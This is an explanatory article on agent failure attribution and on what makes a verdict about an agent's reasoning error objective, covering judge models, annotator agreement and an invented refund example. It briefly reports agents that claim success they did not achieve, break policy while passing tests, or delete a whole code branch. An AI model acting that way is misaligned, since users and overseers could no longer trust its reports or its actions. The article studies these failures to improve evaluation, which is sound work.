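# Objective criteria for judging subtle reasoning errors made by language-model agents

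## The task: finding where an agent's reasoning went wrong

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. Companies use agents to repair code, search the web and handle customers' requests. When an agent fails, somebody has to find the mistake. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the step that caused the failure and, where several agents work together, the agent that took it. Two people, or two language models, can read the same record of an agent's work and name different steps. An objective criterion for a reasoning error would settle such disagreements without relying on another opinion.

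### The agent and its record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments toward a goal with limited human input. Engineers build a scaffold around the language model, made up of prompts, tools and feedback loops. In each cycle of the loop, the model writes its reasoning and then, usually, a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result, or an error message, to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a few calls to thousands.

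A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, with its full record of steps. Researchers also call it a trajectory, trace or transcript. A step is one numbered entry in that record, which can be a piece of written reasoning, a message, or a tool call with its result. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents repairing software often take more than 40 steps, and that the text of a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in another.

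Most grading ignores nearly all of this record and uses an outcome check, which tests only the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent, the check is typically a suite of software tests.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used check of this kind for customer service. It has retail and airline tasks, a written company policy for each domain, and a second language model that plays the customer. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. A run scores 1 if the database ends in that state and the agent's messages contain any required information, such as a sum of money, and 0 otherwise. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes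 that in practice the end state alone decides the score on most tasks. Yao and colleagues wanted to replace "subjective and noisy human judgments" with a repeatable comparison, and they largely succeeded for the final state. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmatic tests of individual steps are much rarer.

### An invented example

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, a retailer's agent must pay the refund due on an $80 order that arrived late. Under the current policy, the refund is 15% of the price minus any earlier refund on the same order (*r* dollars), so the correct payment is 12 − *r* dollars. An outdated version of the policy, with a 10% rate and the same deduction rule, is still on the server.

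| Step | What the agent does | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's request | Nothing amiss |
| 2 | Sends a malformed search for the refund policy | An error message, after which the agent retries |
| 3 | Opens the outdated policy and takes the 10% rate from it | A genuine policy document, with no mark that a newer one exists |
| 4 | Looks up the order | The price and the late delivery, both correct |
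| 5 | Looks up earlier refunds | The amount *r*, correct |
| 6 | Computes 10% of 80 = 8 and forgets to deduct *r* | A correct multiplication |
| 7 | Pays $8 | A payment confirmation |

Step 2 is an overt error, meaning that it leaves a sign in the record. It does no harm because the agent repeats the search and loses only a moment. Steps 3 and 6 cause the damage. Both are subtle errors, which read as plausible and leave no such sign. A reader has to know from outside the run that the policy has changed to find the mistake at step 3, and has to redo the sum with the figure from step 5 to find the one at step 6.

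The payment is off by 8 − (12 − *r*), which is *r* − 4 dollars. The old rate lowers the payment by $4, and the missing deduction raises it by *r* dollars. The customer receives $3 too little if *r* is 1 and $3 too much if *r* is 7. If *r* is 4, the mistakes cancel and the agent pays the correct $8, so the run passes the outcome check even though it contains both mistakes in the same places.

### What an outcome check misses

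Suppose that *r* is 1. The run correctly fails the check, but the developer learns nothing else from the result. Someone who skims the record for signs of trouble will stop at step 2, the only step where anything visibly broke. Huo and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, which typically throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can continue without reporting an error. They write that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have been based on it.

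With *r* = 4 the problem is the opposite, a pass despite faulty reasoning. When Yao and colleagues introduced their benchmark, they acknowledged that a pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent can, for instance, issue a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how often passes hide such violations. They ran agents built on three models through τ-bench and had GPT-5, itself one of the three, compare what each agent had read, told the customer and done. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. They then checked all 131 such runs in the airline domain by hand and upheld GPT-5's finding in 124.

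Some of these cases closely resemble the refund example. One agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool result gave 23:00, but the run passed because the rebooking itself was correct. Another stated a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. Many of the violations, however, concern conduct more than reasoning, such as offering compensation that the policy forbids. Cao and colleagues also say that their audit cannot detect flawed inference that happens to produce correct behaviour, so it could miss an agent that pays the right $8 for the wrong reasons. The 27–78% range is therefore good evidence that passing runs conceal faults, but it does not estimate how often two reasoning errors cancel out.

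*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by coding agents and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix through blind retries, through cycles of breaking and repairing the code, or without proper verification. Its score reflects how orderly a run is and how closely it resembles other passing runs on the same task. A passing run with a low score is messy, but it does not necessarily contain a false step.

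A run with sound reasoning can also fail an outcome check. Pisupati and colleagues describe an agent that computed the right averages in a data-analysis task and rounded them to two decimals. The run counted as wrong because the expected answer was unrounded, although the task had not specified any precision. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a policy loophole that served the customer better. Evaluators should therefore confirm that a run actually failed before looking for the step that caused the failure.

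### Three claims in one verdict

Either a person or a judge model, which is a language model asked to assess another model's run, can read a run to find where it went wrong. Researchers test a judge model by scoring its verdict against a reference label, usually provided by human experts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this label as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names exactly that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

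In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) posed the problem in this form and annotated 184 failures. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% in identifying the step where it went wrong. These results are from models of early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of current judges, but the gap suggests how much harder it is to find the step than the agent.

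A label such as "step 3" combines three claims. If it means that the run failed because the agent relied on an outdated policy at step 3, the claims are that the step is wrong, that the error is relying on an outdated policy, and that this error caused the failure. Some of these claims can be more objective than others.

Comparison with evidence can often settle whether a step is wrong. Lay the current policy beside step 3, or redo the sum at step 6, and there is little left to argue about, provided that everyone accepts the same documents as the standard. (What kinds of mistake count as reasoning errors is a further matter.)

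Judges have more room to disagree about how a step is wrong than about which step is wrong. Suppose three judges all flag step 6. The first reports an arithmetic error, which is false because 10% of 80 is 8. The second correctly reports that the agent ignored the earlier refund it had just looked up. The third objects to the 10% rate, which is wrong but entered the run at step 3. A score that counts only the step number would treat all three answers as the same.

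Pisupati and colleagues measured this difference by having judge models flag errors in customer-service and data-analysis runs, then asking human annotators whether each flag was in the right place and correctly explained. Of 1,131 flags, the annotators accepted 555, found 289 to be in the right place but with a wrong or inadequate explanation, and rejected 287. About a third of the correctly placed flags were therefore poorly explained. The strongest judge's agreement with the annotators was about 88% on location and about 65% on reasoning. Because the annotators reviewed only flagged errors, these figures exclude errors that every judge missed, which probably include many subtle ones.

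Whether the step caused the failure depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and the record contains only what did happen. Step 2 is plainly wrong, and anyone can say how, but it did no harm. Pisupati and colleagues told their judges to flag even steps that were merely inefficient, so a flagged step in their data did not necessarily cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow that a run may contain several mistakes, only some of which lead to failure. They reserve the term "decisive error" for, roughly, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their three expert annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

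The refund run shows why an expert might hesitate. With *r* = 1, steps 3 and 6 both influenced the wrong payment. Whether step 3, step 6, or only the two together caused it depends on what "caused" means, which the example's facts don't settle. With *r* = 4, both steps are just as wrong, but the outcome isn't a failure.

### Who needs such verdicts

Developers need all three claims for debugging. Taking the old policy off the server would fix an error at step 3 but not one at step 6. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which engineers run the system on a benchmark, trace its failures by hand, adjust it and start again. The tracing is slow. Their three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes step-level labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step may take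 substantial expertise in the task's field.

Evaluators want to know why an agent got its score, even when the score is good. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Both get the same score, but only the second is dangerous to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues also list customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent's reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an analysis of τ-bench logs exposed a leak in which an agent in the benchmark's official repository had actual test tasks among its worked examples.

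People who train models risk training them on faulty runs. Sahoo and colleagues observe that collections of runs for training commonly keep every run that passed and treat all passes as equally valuable. Such a collection would include the refund run with *r* = 4 as an example of correct work, even though the run used an outdated rate. Feedback on each step avoids this only if the step verdicts are sound, and judge models can get those verdicts wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that confident claims of success systematically mislead judge models, whatever the actual outcome. For training, whether a step is wrong matters more than whether it caused a failure, so step 6 deserves a low score whether or not *r* is 4.

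## What "objective" can mean for a criterion

Calling the verdict on step 6 objective could mean that the judge had nothing to gain from it, that other judges reached it too, that a rule required it, or that redoing the sum confirms it. These are different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. "Objective" has the same ambiguity when applied to a criterion, which is a stated condition that decides whether a step counts as an error, given the run and named evidence.

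*The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2004) examines this ambiguity in science generally. Douglas observes that people who call a result objective are always telling others to trust it, and she identifies eight senses in what else they mean. She groups the senses by whether one would check them by inspecting people's dealings with the world, an individual's reasoning, or the procedures by which groups reach agreement. She argues that none of the eight reduces to another and that all of them come in degrees. She leaves out any sense that nobody can check in practice, such as knowledge independent of all human thought. That restriction suits error criteria because a developer needs a way to find out whether a verdict deserves trust.

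### Four senses

A verdict is impartial if the judge has no stake in it. This is closest to what Douglas calls detached objectivity, which forbids people to substitute their wishes for evidence but doesn't require them to set aside all values. A retailer that considers a missed overpayment worse than a false alarm may reasonably ask its judges to flag doubtful steps, but it may not ignore the current refund policy because it is inconvenient. A judge model has no salary or reputation to protect, so a practical check is to change irrelevant facts, such as which company built the agent, and see whether the verdict changes.

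Impartiality alone does little to make a criterion objective. Suppose a retailer asks an outsider whether the agent was careless to accept the first policy it found at step 3. She has no stake in the answer, but another outsider may disagree with her. No rule sets how much checking is enough, and no document or calculation will settle the question.

A verdict is agreed if independent judges reach it. Independence requires at least that no judge sees another's answer first. Suppose three engineers who built the refund agent read the run separately, and each concludes that trusting the policy at step 3 was reasonable. All three have a stake in the agent's reputation, no rule defines "reasonable", and the claim has been checked only against their opinions. Their shared interest alone might explain the agreement. Douglas raises this difficulty for what she calls convergent objectivity, where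 several ways of gathering evidence point to the same result. A birdwatcher who recognises a species by both its colouring and its song has better grounds than one who relies on colouring alone, provided that no single source of error affects both observations.

A verdict is rule-bound if the criterion leaves little discretion, meaning little for the judge to settle when applying it. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the corresponding scientific ideal mechanical objectivity. In a 1992 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, they describe a search to replace "individual volition and discretion" in scientific images with mechanical routines. The entry also describes how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to a consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic and not depend on political bargaining.

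People who apply the same precise rule will normally agree, so an example needs two rules to show that the senses differ. Suppose the retailer counts a step as an error whenever it relies on a document more than a year old, while the agent's vendor counts only steps that return an error message. If the outdated policy is two years old, step 3 is an error under the retailer's rule and acceptable under the vendor's. The verdicts conflict even though neither rule leaves room for discretion. Each side has picked the rule that suits it, and nobody has checked whether 10% was the correct rate.

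A verdict is tested against the world if something other than a judge settles whether the step was wrong. Whether the judge followed the rule is a separate question. Suppose an engineer at a rival firm would enjoy seeing the refund agent fail. She suspects there is a newer policy than the one the agent opened at step 3. Two colleagues doubt it, and none of the three has a rule for when to distrust a document. She then lists the files on the server and finds a policy with a 15% rate that was in force on the day of the refund. That file settles whether the step was wrong, even though she had a poor motive, her colleagues disagreed and she worked from a hunch.

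The verdict is still objective even though somebody has to read the file and everyone has to accept the retailer's policy as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about the Eiffel Tower, whose height of 324 metres depends on a standard unit and on conventions for using instruments, but not on who measures it. The retailer could have chosen a rate other than 15%, but the rate it chose is the same for every reader.

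### Objectivity and validity

Suppose a developer counts every recorded step that contains the word "error" as a reasoning error. This criterion is completely rule-bound, and everyone who applies it will get the same result. But it measures the wrong thing, since an error message from a tool is neither necessary nor sufficient for bad reasoning. On the refund run, it flags the harmless step 2 and misses steps 3 and 6.

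The keyword search is reliable but not valid, in the terms used in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026). A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotation, the labelling of data by people or models, and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They argue that annotation teams too often treat agreement as proof of quality, and propose treating annotation as measurement, in four stages. A team defines its concept, turns the definition into an instrument, applies the instrument, and then checks whether the results are reliable and valid. The developer with the keyword search went wrong at the second stage, so running the search more carefully would not help.

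Human judges can fail in the same way. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may agree because they share a misunderstanding of the concept or read ambiguous instructions the same way. The early history of the thermometer shows how hard this can be to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Hasok Chang, recounts that thermometers filled with mercury, air or water gave different readings between 0°C and 100°C. Nobody could check them against a thermometer known to be correct, because investigators disagreed about which one was correct. They came to prefer air thermometers because these agreed with one another best. That gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily the one that best tracked real temperature.

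When human reference labels rest on opinion alone, a judge model's high score against them means that the model agrees with the annotators, who may be wrong.

Disagreement also needs interpreting, because an agreement score alone doesn't distinguish its causes. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. The remedy depends on the source. An annotator who misreads the amount at step 5 can correct the mistake by looking again. Two annotators who differ over whether a malformed search is a reasoning error need clearer instructions. An annotator who has only the record cannot tell that the policy at step 3 is outdated, however careful or well trained, and needs a copy of the current one.

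### "Objective errors" in ReaLMistake

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the few explicit definitions of an objective error. Such an error involves no "ambiguity or subjectivity in the detection process", and annotators can detect it with a yes-or-no verdict and high agreement. The paper introduces ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses from the language models GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Experts labelled each response as containing an error or not.

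This is objectivity in the agreed sense. The definition sets no condition on the judges' interests or on evidence that would settle a dispute. Kamoi and colleagues rely on annotators' agreement to show that they have avoided ambiguity, though the ban on ambiguity may look like a demand for tight rules.

They secured that agreement mainly through their choice of tasks. They considered summarisation unsuitable because people disagree about whether a summary has picked out the important content. They therefore started with four criteria they considered objective and designed tasks to fit them. The reasoning must be logically valid, and the response must follow the explicit instructions, keep to the supplied context, and be factually correct.

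In one task, a model writes a mathematical word problem and its solution while meeting two to four requirements, such as including a particular number or phrase. Kamoi and colleagues kept only requirements that an annotator could check without relying on taste. In the second task, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. The instructions require it to examine every piece of information in the claim and explain its reasoning on each, so an omission violates the instructions and annotators don't have to debate how thorough an answer should be. In the third task, the model answers a factual question, or declares it unanswerable if it contains a factual mistake. Kamoi and colleagues planted many of these mistakes with GPT-4's help.

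Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labeling the responses. One person annotated each response and another verified it. The team dropped 3.8% of cases because the verdict was subjective or the error fell outside the four criteria. To measure agreement, they then tested three annotators on 35 responses from each of six sets, one for each pairing of task and model. The average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain errors with the share of errors the annotator finds.

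This is good evidence that people can agree about errors in tasks built for that purpose, but agreement was weaker on the responses of GPT-4, the stronger model. The annotators found 82% of the labelled errors in GPT-4's mathematical problems, compared with 97% in Llama 2's, and they also found a smaller share of GPT-4's errors on the other two tasks. The exact figures are rough because each set had only 35 responses, but the pattern is what we would expect if better models make less obvious mistakes.

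Much of this may not carry over to agents. Kamoi and colleagues deliberately avoided tasks that require expert knowledge or very long texts, because annotators would find them too difficult. The responses in their dataset average between 75 and 168 tokens, whereas an agent's run can be hundreds of times longer and may require specialist knowledge to judge. Their case for the factual criterion is also weak. They argue that it is objective because earlier studies labelled factual mistakes with a yes or no, but annotators can be made to answer yes or no to almost any question, including a subjective one such as whether a summary is good.

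### Agreement beyond chance

High agreement can also arise by chance. About 80% of the Llama 2 responses in ReaLMistake contain an error, so someone who flagged 80% of responses at random would reach an F1 of about 80. Chance also inflates raw agreement when errors are rare. Two annotators who each mark 10% of runs at random will agree on 82% of them, because they will both leave 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9) and both mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

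Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the judges agree only as often as expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, where one judge answers yes at rate *a* and the other at rate *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

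A recent example is *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring agents on problems with checkable answers. Its documentation defines 17 error codes and states the evidence each one requires and the cases it excludes. Two people separately applied the codes to a sample of failed runs. Zhou and colleagues excluded runs with doubtful outcomes or other defects and kept 42, which gives 42 × 17 = 714 yes-or-no decisions per person. The two people agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.472.

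Rearranging the formula gives the chance rate that these two figures imply:

*p*ₑ = (0.868 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) = 0.396 / 0.528 = 0.75.

Two people marking codes at random, as often as these annotators did, would therefore have agreed about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.548 between the two annotators on the errors they marked, which makes it possible to estimate the counts behind the percentages.

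| Decision about one error code in one run | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| Both annotators marked the error | 57 |
| Only one annotator marked it | 94 |
| Neither marked it | 563 |

In 563 of the 620 agreements, both annotators left the code unmarked. Where at least one of them marked an error, the other marked it too in only 57 of 151 cases, or about 38%. The annotators also judged only whether a type of error occurs somewhere in the run. Requiring them to name the same step as well could have lowered the 57 but not raised it.

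One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the label is. The same two annotators, working just as carefully, would tend to get a lower kappa on rare errors than on frequent ones, so a kappa of 0.47 in one study isn't directly comparable with 0.47 in another. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.55. But even the upper end indicates much weaker agreement than 86.8% suggests.

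The low figure is striking because the codes are unusually detailed. The refund run suggests how judges could still differ. One code covers reliance on a source with a demonstrable defect in its support, relevance or provenance, and excludes objections to a source's "status alone". An annotator could treat a policy being outdated as such a defect or as a matter of status alone. Another code covers any step that conflicts with a verified reference, as step 3 does, but annotators are also warned against using several codes merely to redescribe one error. Careful annotators could give step 3 either code or both.

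Zhou and colleagues also compared the two annotators with a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It agreed with them on 88.0% of decisions on average (kappa 0.538), matching one on 91.5% and the other on 84.5%. This kappa's interval overlaps with the one for the two annotators, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. The figures don't show which annotator was more often right.

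### Independent agreement and endorsement

AlphaDiana's annotators worked separately. Many studies instead have a person review labels that a model has already produced, which takes less work. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check and states openly what it can establish.

HOLogicBench contains 1,379 problems about applying rules in law and expense reimbursement. A model may have to work out which travel policy covers an employee, or whether an exception overrides it, much as the refund agent had to find the right rate. The correct answers are objective in the tested sense, because Wu and colleagues proved them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. They add that a proof shows only what follows from the rules as encoded, so the encoding could still miss a real requirement.

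They had no such proof for errors in the models' written reasoning. They asked GPT-6 Astra to label the errors in 320 outputs, and a member of their team then reviewed 64 of these while able to see Astra's labels. The reviewer fully agreed with the labels for 46 of the 64 outputs (72%) and partly agreed for the other 18. For 57 of the 64 (89.1%), the reviewer and Astra agreed on whether the output contained any definite error.

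That number looks slightly better than AlphaDiana's 86.8%, but the two measure different things. AlphaDiana's annotators had to find the errors themselves, while the HOLogicBench reviewer only had to accept or reject an answer already provided. A reviewer in that position may accept a plausible label they would not have proposed, and may overlook what it omits. The endorsement rate is therefore probably higher than the agreement two separate readings would have produced, but without a blind second reading the size of the difference is unknown. Kappa would not fix this, because its correction for chance assumes that the judges answered independently. The reviewer also had a stake in the results as a member of the team that produced them. Wu and colleagues write that their figures measure neither the accuracy of the labels nor agreement between independent annotators.

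The review still shows where judgements diverge. For 13 outputs on problems where one rule modifies another, the reviewer and Astra agreed every time on whether there was an error, but the reviewer fully endorsed only eight of the annotations. A partial endorsement could mean that the reviewer wanted to add an error, change an error's type or revise the overall classification. As with the flags that Pisupati and colleagues checked, agreement that there was an error was more common than agreement on what the error was.

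Endorsed labels also affect how much weight to give the study's other findings. Among 80 outputs with correct final answers, Astra identified reasoning errors in 12, or 15%. This fits the earlier evidence that passing runs can hide faults, but the labels came from a model, and a human saw only some of them. ReaLMistake also used endorsed labels, with one person annotating and another verifying, but Kamoi and colleagues then tested three annotators against those labels.

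### Can a model's judgement be objective?

Researchers now often use models as judges, so some readers will object that a model's verdict is only one more opinion, however high the reported agreement.

1. An objective verdict does not depend on the discretion of whoever gives it.
2. A model that judges a run always exercises discretion.
3. Agreement among several models cannot make up for the discretion that each of them exercises.
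4. A model's judgement of a run therefore cannot be objective.

If discretion rules out objectivity, most human judgement fails too. AlphaDiana's two annotators had detailed written definitions and still differed on most of the errors that either marked. Discretion is also common in established science. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites the physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that physicists need "good sense" to decide what an experiment implies for a theory. It also cites the philosopher Allan Franklin, who concedes that no algorithm establishes experimental facts but argues that calibration and the elimination of possible errors can settle disputes rationally. The opening premise treats the rule-bound sense of "objective" as the only one. Human discretion may still be better informed than a model's for some tasks, but that's an empirical claim, and the AlphaDiana comparison doesn't support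 it.

A model does not always have much discretion either. Suppose a developer gives a judge model the current refund policy and the criterion that a step is wrong if the rate it uses differs from the rate in the policy. The model only has to compare two rates, such as 10% and 15%. It might still misapply the criterion. When Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models in 2024, listing "error" first of the two possible answers raised the share of errors detected by an average of 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on the wording of the prompt. The strongest models changed little, and all 12 are now old, but the test is worth repeating on any new judge because no sensible criterion depends on the order of the options.

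A tight rule also moves discretion to the person who writes it. The consumer-price index leaves a benefits official nothing to decide, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry it rests on the contested assumption that whatever consumers prefer is better for them. Whoever wrote the refund criterion likewise decided that the current policy is the standard and that relying on an old document in good faith is no excuse. Other people can at least read and dispute those choices, which is harder to do with an impression a judge forms while reading a run.

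The premise about agreement is the hardest to dismiss, because agreement is strong evidence when judges err independently. If three judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every case and be wrong in 20% of them. Models may well share mistakes, since developers train them on overlapping text and by similar methods. Counting the models that agree doesn't show how often they share mistakes when judging agents' runs, so that has to be measured separately.

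Judges can also share a mistake because they lack the same information, regardless of how they were trained. If three models or three people review the record of the refund run without the current policy, they will probably all accept step 3. Giving them the policy would help more than adding any number of judges.

A model's verdict can be objective in the tested sense if anyone can check it, although the sceptic is right that using more models doesn't make a verdict objective. If a judge model reports that step 3 uses a 10% rate but the current policy sets it at 15%, anyone can check the policy. The verdict would be no more objective if a person had made it. Where no document, calculation or experiment can settle the matter, as is often the case when judging which step caused a failure, the best that people or models can offer is agreement between judges who worked separately, corrected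 for chance.

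## What counts as a reasoning error

Looking up a policy or redoing a sum can show that a step fails a test, but someone has to choose the test first. Step 3 of the refund run passes a test of careful reading, because the agent accurately copied the rate from the document it had opened, but the step fails a test of whether that rate was in force.

### Four properties of a sound step

The review *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts tests of written reasoning into four groups. With small changes for agents, these groups give four properties that a reasoning step can lack.

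A step is valid, in the logical sense, if its conclusion follows from its stated premises, which are the facts and earlier results it draws on. Step 6 is invalid. It correctly calculates 10% of 80 as 8, but it doesn't follow that the customer should receive $8, because the policy the agent read also requires it to deduct *r*. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers require the earlier steps to entail the conclusion, while others require only that they don't contradict it, which allows a lucky guess to pass.

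A step is grounded if its premises match the source or the world, and the two standards can give different results. Lee and Hockenmaier define groundedness relative to the question and any documents supplied or retrieved with it. Step 3 is grounded by that definition, since the policy the agent opened does give a 10% rate. To count step 3 as an error, an evaluator must name the current policy as the standard.

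A step is adequately justified if the earlier steps supply what it needs. The closest category in the survey is coherence. For example, a step is incoherent if it adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence inherently more subjective to judge than the other categories. They cite two research groups who disagreed about whether an explanation must include a step as trivial as "A part of something is present in that something".

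A step is relevant to the goal if it helps the agent reach the right result. The survey calls this utility and describes two ways to measure it. One checks whether the step belongs to a known correct solution. The other estimates the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point, which requires no human labels but can reward mistakes. For example, suppose that *r* is 4 and the agent has already adopted the 10% rate. Unless it discovers the newer policy, it will pay the correct $8 only if it also forgets the deduction, so forgetting the deduction would get a high score. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, in one comparison, evaluator models trained on such probabilities were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on validity labels.

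Other schemes divide errors differently. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine types of error by the stage at which they occur: reading the problem, carrying out the reasoning, or managing the process. Its "missing constraints" resembles the forgotten deduction, and its "premature conclusion" overlaps with inadequate justification. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates reasoning from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Both false claims and unsupported assumptions lower the factuality score, so it combines groundedness with justification. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "validity" to mean the soundness of a whole line of reasoning.

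Sorting errors by stage may help a developer decide what to repair, but the four properties are more useful to a judge because each calls for different evidence. A judge needs the source to check groundedness, only the premises and conclusion to check validity, the goal to check relevance, and some rule about how much the agent must show to check justification.

### Own errors and inherited errors

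Suppose again that *r* is 4, so the retailer owes $8. At step 6 the agent may have the right or wrong rate from step 3, and may apply or omit the deduction.

| Rate from step 3 | Deducts the earlier refund? | Result | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Yes | $8 | Sound |
| 15% | No | $12 | Own error |
| 10% | Yes | $4 | Inherited error |
| 10% | No | $8 | Own error on top of a false premise |

The agent that arrives at $4 reasons correctly at step 6, because $4 follows from the rate and the rule it has. Step 6 is an inherited error, meaning that it is false only because it builds correctly on an earlier mistake. The correction belongs at step 3.

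To tell the two kinds of error apart, a judge has to know which earlier steps each step depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, make these links explicit. They define the premises *P*ᵢ of a step *s*ᵢ as a set of earlier steps that is just large enough to check it. If *F* is 1 when a step can be verified from a given set and 0 when it cannot, then

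*F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1, and *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ without *s*ⱼ) = 0 for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ.

A language model first lists the premises of each step. It then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those premises, on the theory that irrelevant text distracts the model. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps and their premises, and marks a step as inheriting an error if it passed its own checks but has a faulty premise. In the refund run, step 6 has steps 3, 4 and 5 as premises, and step 7 has step 6. With *r* = 1, step 6 has an error of its own and step 7 inherits one.

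Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions to mathematical word problems. Seven models judged each step, once with the whole solution up to that point and once with only the premises the model itself had picked out. The reported gain in accuracy was 6 to 16 percentage points, but the smallest Llama model's accuracy on competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. The largest improvement was on inherited errors, as these results for incorrect solutions to grade-school problems show.

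| Judge model | Type of step | Accuracy with the whole solution so far | Accuracy with premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| | Own error | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| | Inherited error | 12.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| | Own error | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| | Inherited error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Part of this improvement probably arises because the algorithm traces the consequences of a mistake once the model has found it, so the model doesn't have to recognise them itself. The method also produces more false alarms, particularly with Llama, which misjudged about 3% of correct steps when given the whole solution and 11% when given only the premises. Both models are old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current judges, and newer models may gain less from the method. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two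 of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

The method has two remaining difficulties with agents' runs. First, it can miss evidence that the agent ignored. A proper check of step 6 needs the earlier refund from step 5, but a model asked what the calculation draws on might leave out step 5 because the agent ignored it. Second, the method can miss mistakes that only evidence outside the run would reveal. No step contains the current policy, so step 3 would pass its checks, and the algorithm would have no mistake there to trace forward.

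### The first-error rule

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided the question of whether later steps inherit an error by ignoring everything after the first mistake. Their benchmark contains 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, and a judge model must identify the earliest wrong step in each or declare every step correct. They argue that after a mistake, the correctness of later steps becomes "ambiguous or debatable". For example, if a solution finds *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

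A judge's score on the benchmark combines *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, with *b*, the share of sound solutions that it accepts:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

This score differs from the F1 score in ReaLMistake, which didn't involve locating a step. A judge that accepts everything has *b* = 1 but *a* = 0, so it scores 0. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses both the rule and the score.

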